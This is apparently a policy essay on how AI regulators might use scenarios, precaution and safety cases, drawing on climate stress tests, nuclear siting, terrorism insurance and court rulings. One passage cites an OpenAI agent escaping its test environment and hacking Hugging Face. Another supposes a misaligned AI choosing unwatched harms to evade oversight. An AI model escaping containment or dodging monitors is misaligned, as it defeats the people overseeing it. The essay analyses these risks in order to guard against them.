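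Readers understood probability terms better when the sentence itself included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". A regulator could require this of developers with almost no effort. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers may interpret the same word differently when the consequences seem worse, so including the range matters more for catastrophes.

### Should a scenario have a probability?

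The IPCC does not apply its likelihood scale to everything. In 2000 it published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its 2001 report projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100, and readers could not tell how likely 5.8°C was.

That May, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature*. He argued that policymakers would need probabilities to decide how much to spend, and that if the experts didn't supply them, people who knew less would invent their own. He also showed that treating all the scenarios as equally likely would not solve the problem, because apparently neutral ways of combining them with climate models gave quite different chances of dangerous warming.

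Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in July. They argued that society's future happens only once, so researchers cannot derive its probabilities from repeated observations as natural scientists can. Population, income and technology also influence one another, so researchers cannot sample them independently. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that experts' guesses would hide the uncertainty and wanted researchers to study the whole range of outcomes.

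Emissions depend on policy, so a government that estimates the likelihood of high emissions is partly predicting its own decisions. An AI developer likewise controls whether it releases a model without adequate safeguards, so the regulator should ask it for a commitment instead of a forecast. Scenarios are a good way to vary what attackers or competitors do, which the developer does not control.

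Grübler and Nakicenovic had good reasons to distrust the probabilities, but Schneider was right about how people would behave without them. In 2011 researchers published four new pathways, the highest of which was RCP8.5. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The pathway assumed fast population growth, slow technical progress and heavy coal use, and its emissions were near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy.

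Many papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", and newspapers reported the results as what would happen if governments did nothing. The pathway was useful to researchers because strong warming makes effects easier to distinguish from natural variation. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it because total emissions since 2005 had closely followed it. The IPCC's 2021 report did give a rough probability for the scenario, since it considered the likelihood of such high emissions low.

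An unlikely scenario can still be a good test. An engineer who used RCP8.5 to check whether a sewer would cope with extreme rain did nothing wrong, but an economist who used it alone to predict the cost of climate change probably overstated that cost. AI regulators should therefore require developers to state the purpose of each scenario and whether it is meant to be typical, severe or the worst credible case.

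### The Bank of England's three futures

In 2021 the Bank of England gave the largest British banks and insurers three 30-year climate scenarios. The Bank's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes them as plausible futures and "not forecasts".

In "Early Action", the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide rises steadily from about $30 to nearly $900 by 2050. In "Late Action", it stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs to more than $1,000, causing a recession. In "No Additional Action", governments do nothing more and warming reaches 3.3°C. That much warming would come later in the century, but the Bank moved it forward to fit the scenario's 30 years.

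Each firm estimated its own losses and had to assess its largest corporate customers one by one. A bank might ask whether a particular oil company could still repay its loans at the new carbon price. To make the results easier to interpret, the firms assumed they would keep the loans and investments they held at the end of 2020. This probably raised the estimated losses, since in practice a bank would stop lending to failing industries.

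Under Late Action, banks' loan losses more than doubled, adding about £110 billion over 30 years. Under No Additional Action, they rose by only about half, so on the banks' figures alone it looked cheaper to do nothing than to act late. Insurers, however, expected No Additional Action to hurt them most. The scenario left out migration and conflict, and banks were worse at assessing floods than carbon prices. It also stopped in year 30, while the damage was still growing, so whoever chooses where a scenario ends can change which option looks best.

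The loss totals were very uncertain. The environmental think tank Green Alliance's briefing *Bank of England's Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022) puts banks' and insurers' combined losses at £334 billion under the No Additional Action scenario. But when different firms assessed the same corporate customers, the highest projected loss rates were on average about ten times the lowest. Bank of England staff also thought the increase in British insurance losses could be up to four times the increase insurers had submitted.

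That tenfold gap may be the most useful result of the exercise. Because every firm used the same scenarios, the Bank of England could see that the gap came from the firms' methods and data. If each bank had written its own scenario, a low projected loss might have meant a strong bank, a crude model or a mild scenario.

The Bank could also see the combined effect of the firms' plans. Insurers planned to charge more for homes at risk of flooding, which made sense for each insurer. But about 7% of the households they covered could then have lost their insurance, and banks would have become reluctant to lend against those homes. An AI regulator should look for the same problem. If several developers each plan to cut off access to their systems during a cyberattack, the regulator should check what would happen to hospitals if they all did so on the same day.

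### A test nobody could fail

The Bank said in advance that it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements, the rules on how much of their own money banks must hold against losses. In the US stress test of 2009, by contrast, regulators told 10 of the 19 largest banks to raise about $75 billion. The Bank's decision was partly justified, because the methods were immature and a binding test would have rewarded firms for submitting low loss estimates. It also gave firms individual feedback and used the results in supervising them. But a regulator who runs such an exercise year after year without basing any decision on it is collecting numbers as a formality.

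Other critics thought the scenarios themselves were too mild. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), British actuaries and climate scientists argued that models common in finance left out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and so produced implausibly low estimates of the economic losses from severe warming.

When everybody uses the same scenarios, an error in them affects everybody's results. Many regulators use scenarios from a network of central banks, which in 2024 adopted a *Nature* paper's estimate of the economic damage from climate change. Other researchers found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had inflated the estimate. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss of global output by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%. The paper was retracted in December 2025.

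That same month the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, replaced its supervisory rules on climate risk with *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025). The authority tells firms they can't rely on historical data for climate risk and should use scenarios, which may be qualitative or quantitative. The more exposed a firm is, the more sophisticated its analysis should be. Its board must agree on the choice of scenarios and the reasons for it, and the firm must be able to explain the judgements behind the results.

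Where good data don't exist, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to use substitutes and "not leave any material risks unrecognised". If the uncertainty is large, they should also vary their assumptions and see how much the results change. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Climate risk under the clock*, firms must use the analysis in their business decisions and may use narratives for the distant future. Firms had six months to find the gaps between the rules and their own practice.

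The rules also encourage reverse stress tests, though Hymans Robertson's *PRA finalises expectations on managing climate-related risks* notes that firms no longer have to run them. In a reverse stress test, the firm starts from its own failure and works backwards to find what could cause it. An AI developer could start from "our model helped somebody release a dangerous virus" and list every combination of failures that would allow it. This suits deep uncertainty well because the developer has to look for its own weak points and can't pick a scenario it already knows it will survive.

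### A sea wall that somebody can raise later

A nuclear power station and its waste may stay on the coast for well over a century. Wilby et al. (2011) considered how the sea might threaten new British sites over the next two centuries. Nobody has a credible probability for sea level that far ahead. In its 2021 report, the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 if emissions are very high. It gave this finding low confidence, citing deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave.

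The British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, expects operators to allow for the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of climate change over a station's lifetime. It also uses a "credible maximum" scenario called H++. The version British scientists published in 2009 put sea level rise around the UK at up to 1.9 metres by 2100. Under *Principles for Flood and Coastal Erosion Risk Management* (Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency, 2022), developers of new stations in England have to show that they could adapt the site to the credible maximum, but they don't have to build for it at once.

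Suppose a sea wall can cope with a rise of 1 metre, and its foundations are strong enough to add another metre later. Planning and building the extension would take 15 years. In the worst case the sea would rise by 2 cm a year, or 30 cm during the work, so the owner must start when it has risen by 70 cm. The owner can plan this way, and an inspector can check the foundations, the money set aside and the tide gauge, without either of them knowing how likely the worst case is.

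AI developers could set their safety margins in the same way. Suppose a model needs new safeguards once it scores 80% on a dangerous-capability test. If the safeguards take six months to build and scores could rise by 5 points a month, the developer should start building them at 50%. If it waited until 60%, they could be two months late. The rate of increase is hard to estimate because AI capabilities can jump, unlike sea level, so the developer must also be willing to hold back a model until the safeguards are ready.

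The UK nuclear regulator sets no universal height for sea walls but decides case by case and requires safety margins, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. This lets it use the latest science but makes its decisions harder for developers to predict. The extreme scenarios it uses can also go out of date. The regulator has hired the engineering firm Arup to examine whether they need changing (*Arup to evaluate risks of extreme climate change for UK nuclear regulator*). Its inspectors have also visited five nuclear sites to check that operators use recent projections (World Nuclear News' *UK regulator completes site-based climate change inspections*).

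A scenario achieves little if the operator is free to ignore it. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the height the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

Credible maximums work well for floods because a wall that keeps out a 2-metre rise also keeps out every smaller one. Attacks on AI systems can't be ranked this way, because a filter that defeats ten experts with €1 million may still fail against 100,000 amateurs who share their tricks online. The regulator would need a maximum for each kind of attacker, and a filter that withstood them all would still be untested against kinds nobody had considered.

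### One team to imagine, another to price

Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation" to widen the list. One team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. An agency then publishes each story with its estimates, and the process starts again.

The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from any future large attack. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has described an imaginary attack and asked insurers what it would cost them. One scenario had a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

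US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives insurers' latest estimates of their losses from hypothetical attacks. They estimated about $1.5 billion for an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and about $14.6 billion for an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, combined with a cyberattack on the cloud services those centres support. Only $1.6 billion of the Ashburn total came from damaged property and injured workers. Nearly all the rest came from the cyberattack, so a planner who focused only on protecting the buildings would have missed most of the loss.

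Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, put the programme's cost at only $4 million to $7 million a year and its response rate at 90% or more. They want the government to run a similar exercise for AI.

The Treasury's exercise asks insurers to estimate the cost of an attack but not its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal requires both, because it multiplies frequency by average loss. The expected loss from the Ashburn attack would be about $73 million a year if it happened once in 200 years, but about $7 million a year if it happened once in 2,000 years. The insurers' answers don't help anyone choose between these estimates.

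Their mathematical case for speculation depends on those frequencies. Suppose the imagined catastrophes have a combined expected loss of $100 million a year, and an analyst who never writes scenarios would still think of catastrophes that account for 30% of it. That analyst's estimate is then $70 million too low. But this shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimates. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in these, since there is no real catastrophe to check them against, but assume that the errors average out to zero. If most insurers bought the same faulty model, the errors would not average out, however many rounds the insurers ran.

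Separating the writers from the underwriters should still help. Writers may be tempted to make a story as frightening as possible, and underwriters who had no part in it can judge it improbable. But vivid detail can mislead underwriters too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a breakdown in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question added that the Soviet Union would first invade Poland, although both events together cannot be more likely than the breakdown alone. Underwriters could guard against this by estimating how often that general type of attack occurs, and only then reading the story.

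Detail is more useful for finding ways to stop an attack. In one story by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist asks an AI model for help with a poison, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. Each stage suggests a countermeasure, such as monitoring for these requests or alerting laboratories. A regulator can ask the developer which stage its own safeguards would interrupt, and then test those safeguards, without estimating the story's probability.

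Insurers may be less help with AI than with terrorism. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI from their policies because they lack data on the frequency and size of losses. The Treasury has also stopped asking insurers about liability claims, meaning claims against whoever is legally at fault, because these are so hard to predict. Such claims might be a large part of the losses after an AI catastrophe. Insurers also count only insured losses, which would be a small part of the harm in a pandemic.

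### Who should write the scenarios?

A realistic stress test can prove that a plan survives the events in its scenarios. A plan that fails any of them is inadequate, but passing them all doesn't prove that the list of scenarios is complete. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European stress test of July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October, because the test had not fully covered the losses and the loss of funding that Dexia suffered in the euro crisis.

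Nobody can prove that a list of routes to a catastrophe is complete, but a regulator can estimate how many are missing by having two teams write lists separately. Suppose one team lists 20 routes, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to miss the same routes, as people with the same training often do, so the regulator should choose teams with different backgrounds.

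The developer shouldn't write all of its own scenarios, because it would be tempted to choose ones it can survive. But it knows its model better than anyone else and may see dangers that outsiders miss. The regulator should therefore write a core set that every developer must use, as the Bank of England did, and require each developer to add scenarios specific to its own model. Outside specialists, including penetration testers, should also write some.

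Some scenarios should stay secret until the test, since a developer that knows the exact attack can prepare for only that attack. Carpenter and colleagues also favor secrecy because a misaligned AI that learned which harms people were watching for might choose a different one.

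## Precaution: who must prove what when the evidence is incomplete

A good scenario can show how an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe, but the regulator still has to decide whether that possibility justifies restricting the model. Many people would turn to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that regulators shouldn't wait for proof of harm. The European Parliament's research service found no universally accepted definition of it (EPRS, 2015). In 2002 Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers pointed out that people use the name for three principles, which place very different requirements on a developer.

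### Three principles with one name

The mildest precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments adopted it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) quotes. Under the declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much.

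Under a stronger principle, a regulator may restrict a product on evidence that falls short of proof. Under the strongest, the developer must prove the product safe before selling it. A group of scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear this burden of proof.

Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a new AI model helps novices make a dangerous virus. Under the Rio wording, the regulator can't reject a cheap safeguard just because the tests were inconclusive. Under a rule that lets regulators act on uncertain evidence, it may also suspend the model. Under a rule that makes the developer prove safety first, the model stays off the market until better tests show it is safe. Disputes about precaution often go unresolved because critics attack the duty to prove safety first while defenders quote Rio.

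According to EPRS, most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. Anyone who wants developers to prove safety first therefore needs a further argument.

### Should developers have to prove safety first?

The usual argument has three premises: the harm may be irreversible, the developer knows the product best, and a delay is less damaging than a mistake.

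Irreversibility is a bigger problem for downloadable models than for those a company can switch off. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has value when a step cannot be undone and better information is on its way. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug to be approved.

The developer usually knows its product best, though not necessarily the criminals who might misuse it. Regulators therefore have good reason to make it supply evidence, but not to let it judge that evidence, because it can also hide more than anyone else, for example by running ten tests and submitting only the six that went well.

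The history of thalidomide supports the premise about delay. In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States as a sedative. Under the law of the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and repeatedly ruled the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected some 10,000 children worldwide. American patients had lost little by waiting, because they could take other sedatives.

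In other cases the delay costs more, and a simple calculation helps. Let *D* be the cost of delay, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, *p* the chance that the product would cause it, and *q* the chance that tests during the delay would reveal the danger in time. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *D*. Suppose a year's delay costs €1 billion, a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, and the tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger. Waiting then makes sense if *p* is above 0.2%.

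Even if nobody has a credible value for *p*, the regulator can ask the developer why it believes *p* is below 0.2%. If the tests have only a 1% chance of revealing the danger, the break-even value of *p* rises to 10%, so a delay in which nobody learns much is hard to defend.

The argument also depends on the developer being able to prove that the product is safe. No amount of testing can prove that a product will never do harm, as the aircraft software engineers found. A law that requires such proof therefore bans the product in effect.

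### The Commission's conditions

The Commission issued its communication in February 2000, after BSE and during disputes over hormones in beef and GM crops. It chose the principle that officials may act despite uncertainty, but attached conditions. They must first identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the science as completely as possible and find that too much uncertainty remains to determine the risk. Any measure must then be proportionate and consistent with measures in similar cases. Officials must also weigh the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and may conclude that they should do nothing.

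The communication mostly leaves the burden of proof unchanged. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, explains that consumers usually have to show that a product on the market is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions because companies need approval before selling them. For other products, officials may require the producer to prove safety in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule. The EU later went further for chemicals, with REACH's rule of "no data, no market".

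The Commission also separates the caution of scientists from the caution of officials. Suppose a scientist divides a harmless dose by 100 to allow for uncertainty, and an official who doesn't know this halves the result for the same reason. The limit is then 200 times lower than the harmless dose, a margin neither of them chose. An AI developer should therefore state where it has already been cautious, so that the regulator can decide how much more caution to add.

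None of this requires a number. As the Commission points out, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rejected a WTO panel's view that a risk assessment had to be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk. The dispute was over the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and the EU still lost in 1998 because its studies dealt with the cancer risk of the hormones in general, not with residues in meat from treated cattle. An AI regulator could likewise excuse a developer from stating a probability but still require it to study the specific model it wants to release.

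### An antibiotic in animal feed

The leading European case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use in December 1998, and Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, that the bacteria or their resistance genes would pass to people through meat or contact, and that patients would then get infections that related human medicines could no longer cure. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in animals, but nobody had shown that virginiamycin in feed had harmed a patient. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health.

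Pfizer first asked the EU's Court of First Instance to suspend the ban. The court's president refused in 1999 because the risk could not be ruled out and the consequences would be very serious, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. That may be enough for an emergency order, but it is too weak a test for a permanent ban, since almost no risk can be ruled out completely.

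The court upheld the ban in its full judgment of September 2002. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the two limits the court set. A risk assessment need not provide "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real or of how serious its effects would be. But authorities may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture.

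Between those limits, the authorities had to show that they had carried out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, using independent and excellent advice, and that the data available at the time supported the existence of a risk. They could not ban a product merely because its maker had failed to prove zero risk. To reject their own committee's conclusion, they needed reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The EU relied on other expert reports and a new study in which resistance had spread between bacteria inside live rats. The study made one doubtful step in the argument more credible, though it did not prove that people would be harmed.

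A regulator could examine an AI scenario step by step in the same way. OpenAI's agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face is evidence for an early step towards loss of control, in which a model gets out and breaks into other systems. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which people try to stop the model and fail. The court's test would probably let a regulator act before anyone had observed those later steps, provided that experts had good reason to think them possible. The test does not help with a harm that nobody has identified.

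### Benzene and the "mathematical straitjacket"

American workplace regulators faced a stricter test. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in factory air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Benzene can cause leukaemia, and OSHA reasoned that since nobody had found a safe dose, the limit should be as low as industry could manage. ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) describes the evidence of harm at 10 ppm as "sketchy at best".

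In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk, which OSHA had not tried to do.

OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, but it did not have to show that a worker would more likely than not get leukaemia. A 1-in-1,000 chance of death might be a significant risk, as long as the evidence showed that the chance was probably about that high. Under deep uncertainty, a regulator can fail this test even when the danger is real. If experts give only a 30% chance that a model creates a significant risk of catastrophe, a regulator would fail the Benzene test but might pass the Pfizer test.

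Stevens wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not need anything approaching scientific certainty. The agency could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But he gave numerical examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well worry about a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour. OSHA came to treat 1 in 1,000 as a benchmark and to base its limits for carcinogens on quantitative estimates. An AI regulator that gives a figure only as an example should expect developers to treat it as the rule.

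In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA returned to the 1 ppm limit in 1987, with better data. It estimated that working for 45 years at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. The seven-year delay between the decision and the new rule may therefore have led to more deaths, though researchers had to gather the better data.

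In both the European Pfizer case and the American Benzene case, the authorities had to present evidence of risk first. The cases differed in how much the authorities had to show, so the contrast is not simply that Europe makes companies prove safety and America makes regulators prove danger. Benzene also interpreted only one statute. Congress had already made drug companies prove safety, and it could do the same for AI developers.

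### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. If regulators must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, they can neither approve a risky vaccine nor refuse it, because refusal also puts people at risk. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

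Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and in 1999 it was killing several hundred thousand children a year, nearly all in poorer countries. That year, the American manufacturer of an early rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in perhaps 1 in 10,000 infants. In poorer countries, the vaccine might have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Replacements took years to arrive, partly because their makers tested each one on more than 60,000 infants to check for the same side effect.

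The objection is strong against anyone who relies on uncertainty alone, because the effects of refusing a product are as uncertain as the effects of approving it. Someone who wants regulators to refuse a product when the evidence is evenly balanced has to explain why the two risks differ, for instance because one is irreversible. Sunstein himself accepts special caution against catastrophes.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, replied in 2007 that precaution was meant as a way of investigating, not as a rule that produces decisions. It involves considering more alternatives, consulting more kinds of expert, looking for signs of ignorance and asking who would benefit. On that view, Sunstein has refuted a position that careful defenders don't hold. Stirling's version is useful before a decision, and would have led the vaccine's American critics to ask about children in other countries.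 But the inquiry has to end at some point, and if the results are inconclusive, the regulator still needs to know which side should lose.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a rule that settles the choice, but only under narrow conditions. Under this rule, regulators should choose the option with the least bad worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, if the other options carry a realistic possibility of catastrophe, and if they care relatively little about what they would give up by choosing the safer option.

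Restricting frontier AI may not meet the condition that a precaution gives up little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He runs Anthropic and so has an interest in this view, but if it is even partly right, the lost benefits would not be trivial. The condition is easier to meet when the restriction covers one narrow ability, such as advising on how to make viruses more dangerous, because most people would never miss it.

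Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argues that if a regulator considers a possible catastrophe on slight evidence, it must also consider, on equally slight evidence, the catastrophes its own restrictions might cause. Amodei argues against a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. By Steel's test, a regulator should scrutinize the evidence for that scenario as closely as the evidence that an AI might escape control.

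### The code's recital and a 90-day wait

In its recital on the precautionary principle, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* concludes only that companies should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. For example, if few investment firms use a model for trading but the number doubles every six months, the company developing it should consider whether the model could destabilise markets, even though it has no data on such a harm yet. This is close to the Rio principle, since missing data do not excuse the company from listing the risk.

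Another recital, on managing risk throughout a model's life, is stricter. Companies will often have to use state-of-the-art measures unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with less advanced ones. If the evidence is balanced, they should therefore use the state-of-the-art measures. But neither recital requires them to prove a model safe before release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed stronger measures for American law in November, including mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. The most novel is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The aim is to stop AI systems from building ever stronger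 successors without human understanding.

The regulator could start the waiting period without proving anything, so inconclusive evidence would at first count against the developer. But the period would end whether or not anyone had learned more, as it did under the drug law that Kelsey applied. The Commission's communication instead keeps a precautionary measure in place while the evidence is incomplete and the risk still seems too high. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. A law would have to specify whether the agency must justify the extension or the developer must justify ending it.

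The rule would delay research only slightly after a small improvement in AI and much more after a large one, when regulators would most want the time. Suppose researchers work 1.8 times as fast with the old model as with no AI, and 2 times as fast with the new one. During a 90-day wait, they would complete work that would take 162 days without AI, instead of 180. With the new model they could make up the missing 18 days' worth in 9 days, so the wait would delay them by 9 days. If the old model doubled their speed and the new one multiplied it by 10, the same wait would delay them by 72 days.

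Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström, a mathematical statistician who wants development to stop, calculates that over six generations of models these waits would gain humanity only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. If each new model were only slightly better than the last, as in the example of 1.8 and 2, the total would be little more than a week.

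Anthropic's other delay may be more useful. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and in the meantime found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though that count doesn't show how many of them mattered. It has promised to wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, so the length of the delay depends partly on what it learns. A regulator could ask for the same condition and have someone outside the company judge the progress.

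David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, rejects the whole approach. In September he said that safety was up to developers and that the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the makers of many small custom models cannot.

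Sacks has a point about costs. A $5 million assessment would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but half for one that earns $10 million. His objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities and not to, say, an insurer's customised chatbot. Exempting every small model would also be risky, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards. The Commission worried in 2000 that governments would use precaution as disguised protectionism, and its requirement to treat comparable cases alike is a reasonable check here. A new company with a model as capable as Anthropic's should face the same tests, and a company with a much weaker model should face fewer.

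### What would discharge the burden?

A precautionary rule can determine who loses when the evidence is balanced, as the approval requirement in one of the current federal bills would, but it does not specify what evidence the developer needs to win.

European courts have found these cases easier to decide when a limit already exists. In 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the approval of paraquat, a weedkiller, after Sweden challenged it. The law required workers who used the product as recommended to stay below an official exposure limit. In a field study in Guatemala, at least one worker had exceeded that limit, so the judges did not have to estimate how many people would fall ill. Leonelli (2020), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, describes the court's approach in such cases as one of "quantitative thresholds".

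Frontier AI has no such limit. If a law required only proof that a model is "safe", one official might accept a week of failed attacks on the model's filters and another might demand a year, though both would be placing the burden of proof on the developer. The paraquat judges also held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about safety can defeat an approval, even if it doesn't resolve the scientific uncertainty. An AI law would need a similar rule. Otherwise, when an outside team gets past a filter in an afternoon, the developer can reply that its own tests went well and that the evidence is mixed.

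## Written safety arguments and how to challenge them

When a developer's test results are good and an outside team's are bad, the regulator needs to know what each test was meant to prove. In some dangerous industries, companies must set this out in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British offshore oil companies have had to write them since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought operators should work out the dangers of their own platforms instead of just following detailed government rules.

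### A small case and a doubt that breaks it

A safety case starts with a top claim, which the developer divides into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence. The developer must also give an argument for why the smaller claims, if true, establish the top one.

Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model won't help amateurs carry out ransomware attacks. It offers three sub-claims.

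| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amateurs can't take over a firm's network by themselves | 30 amateurs with a search engine tried for a week, and all failed |
| The model can't do it by itself, even without safeguards | The model failed all 40 tests of this skill |
| Criminals won't get much more out of the model than the testers did | Skilled testers spent four weeks trying to improve its results |

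The argument is that attackers must take over the network before they can lock the firm's files. If neither the amateurs nor the model can do that, the attack fails.

A critic asks whether an amateur and the model could do together what neither can do alone. The regulator arranges a trial in which 20 amateurs use the model, and six take over the network. The fault was in the argument, which overlooked people and models working together. All three sub-claims may still be true, and nobody has found a mistake in the evidence. If the developer had submitted only its test results, the critic might never have noticed the omission.

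Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. This one refuted the top claim, but often a defeater only removes the support for a claim. For example, if a model fails a task in all 40 tests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, by the three-divided-by-*n* rule, so the tests don't quite show that it "can't" do the task. The model may still be harmless, but if the developer bears the burden of proof, it has to run more tests, make a weaker claim, or add safeguards and base its argument on them.

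### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot air pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

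Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. Writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The case also rated fuel leaks as "improbable", meaning they would affect only one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. An RAF inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 leaks a year.

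The 30 years of flying were some evidence of safety, as a long history of safe use is for ordinary maize. They were weaker evidence about the safety of worn pipes and seals, or of mid-air refuelling, which engineers had added in a hurry during the Falklands War of 1982.

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or instructions, with no data on whether the cases worked.

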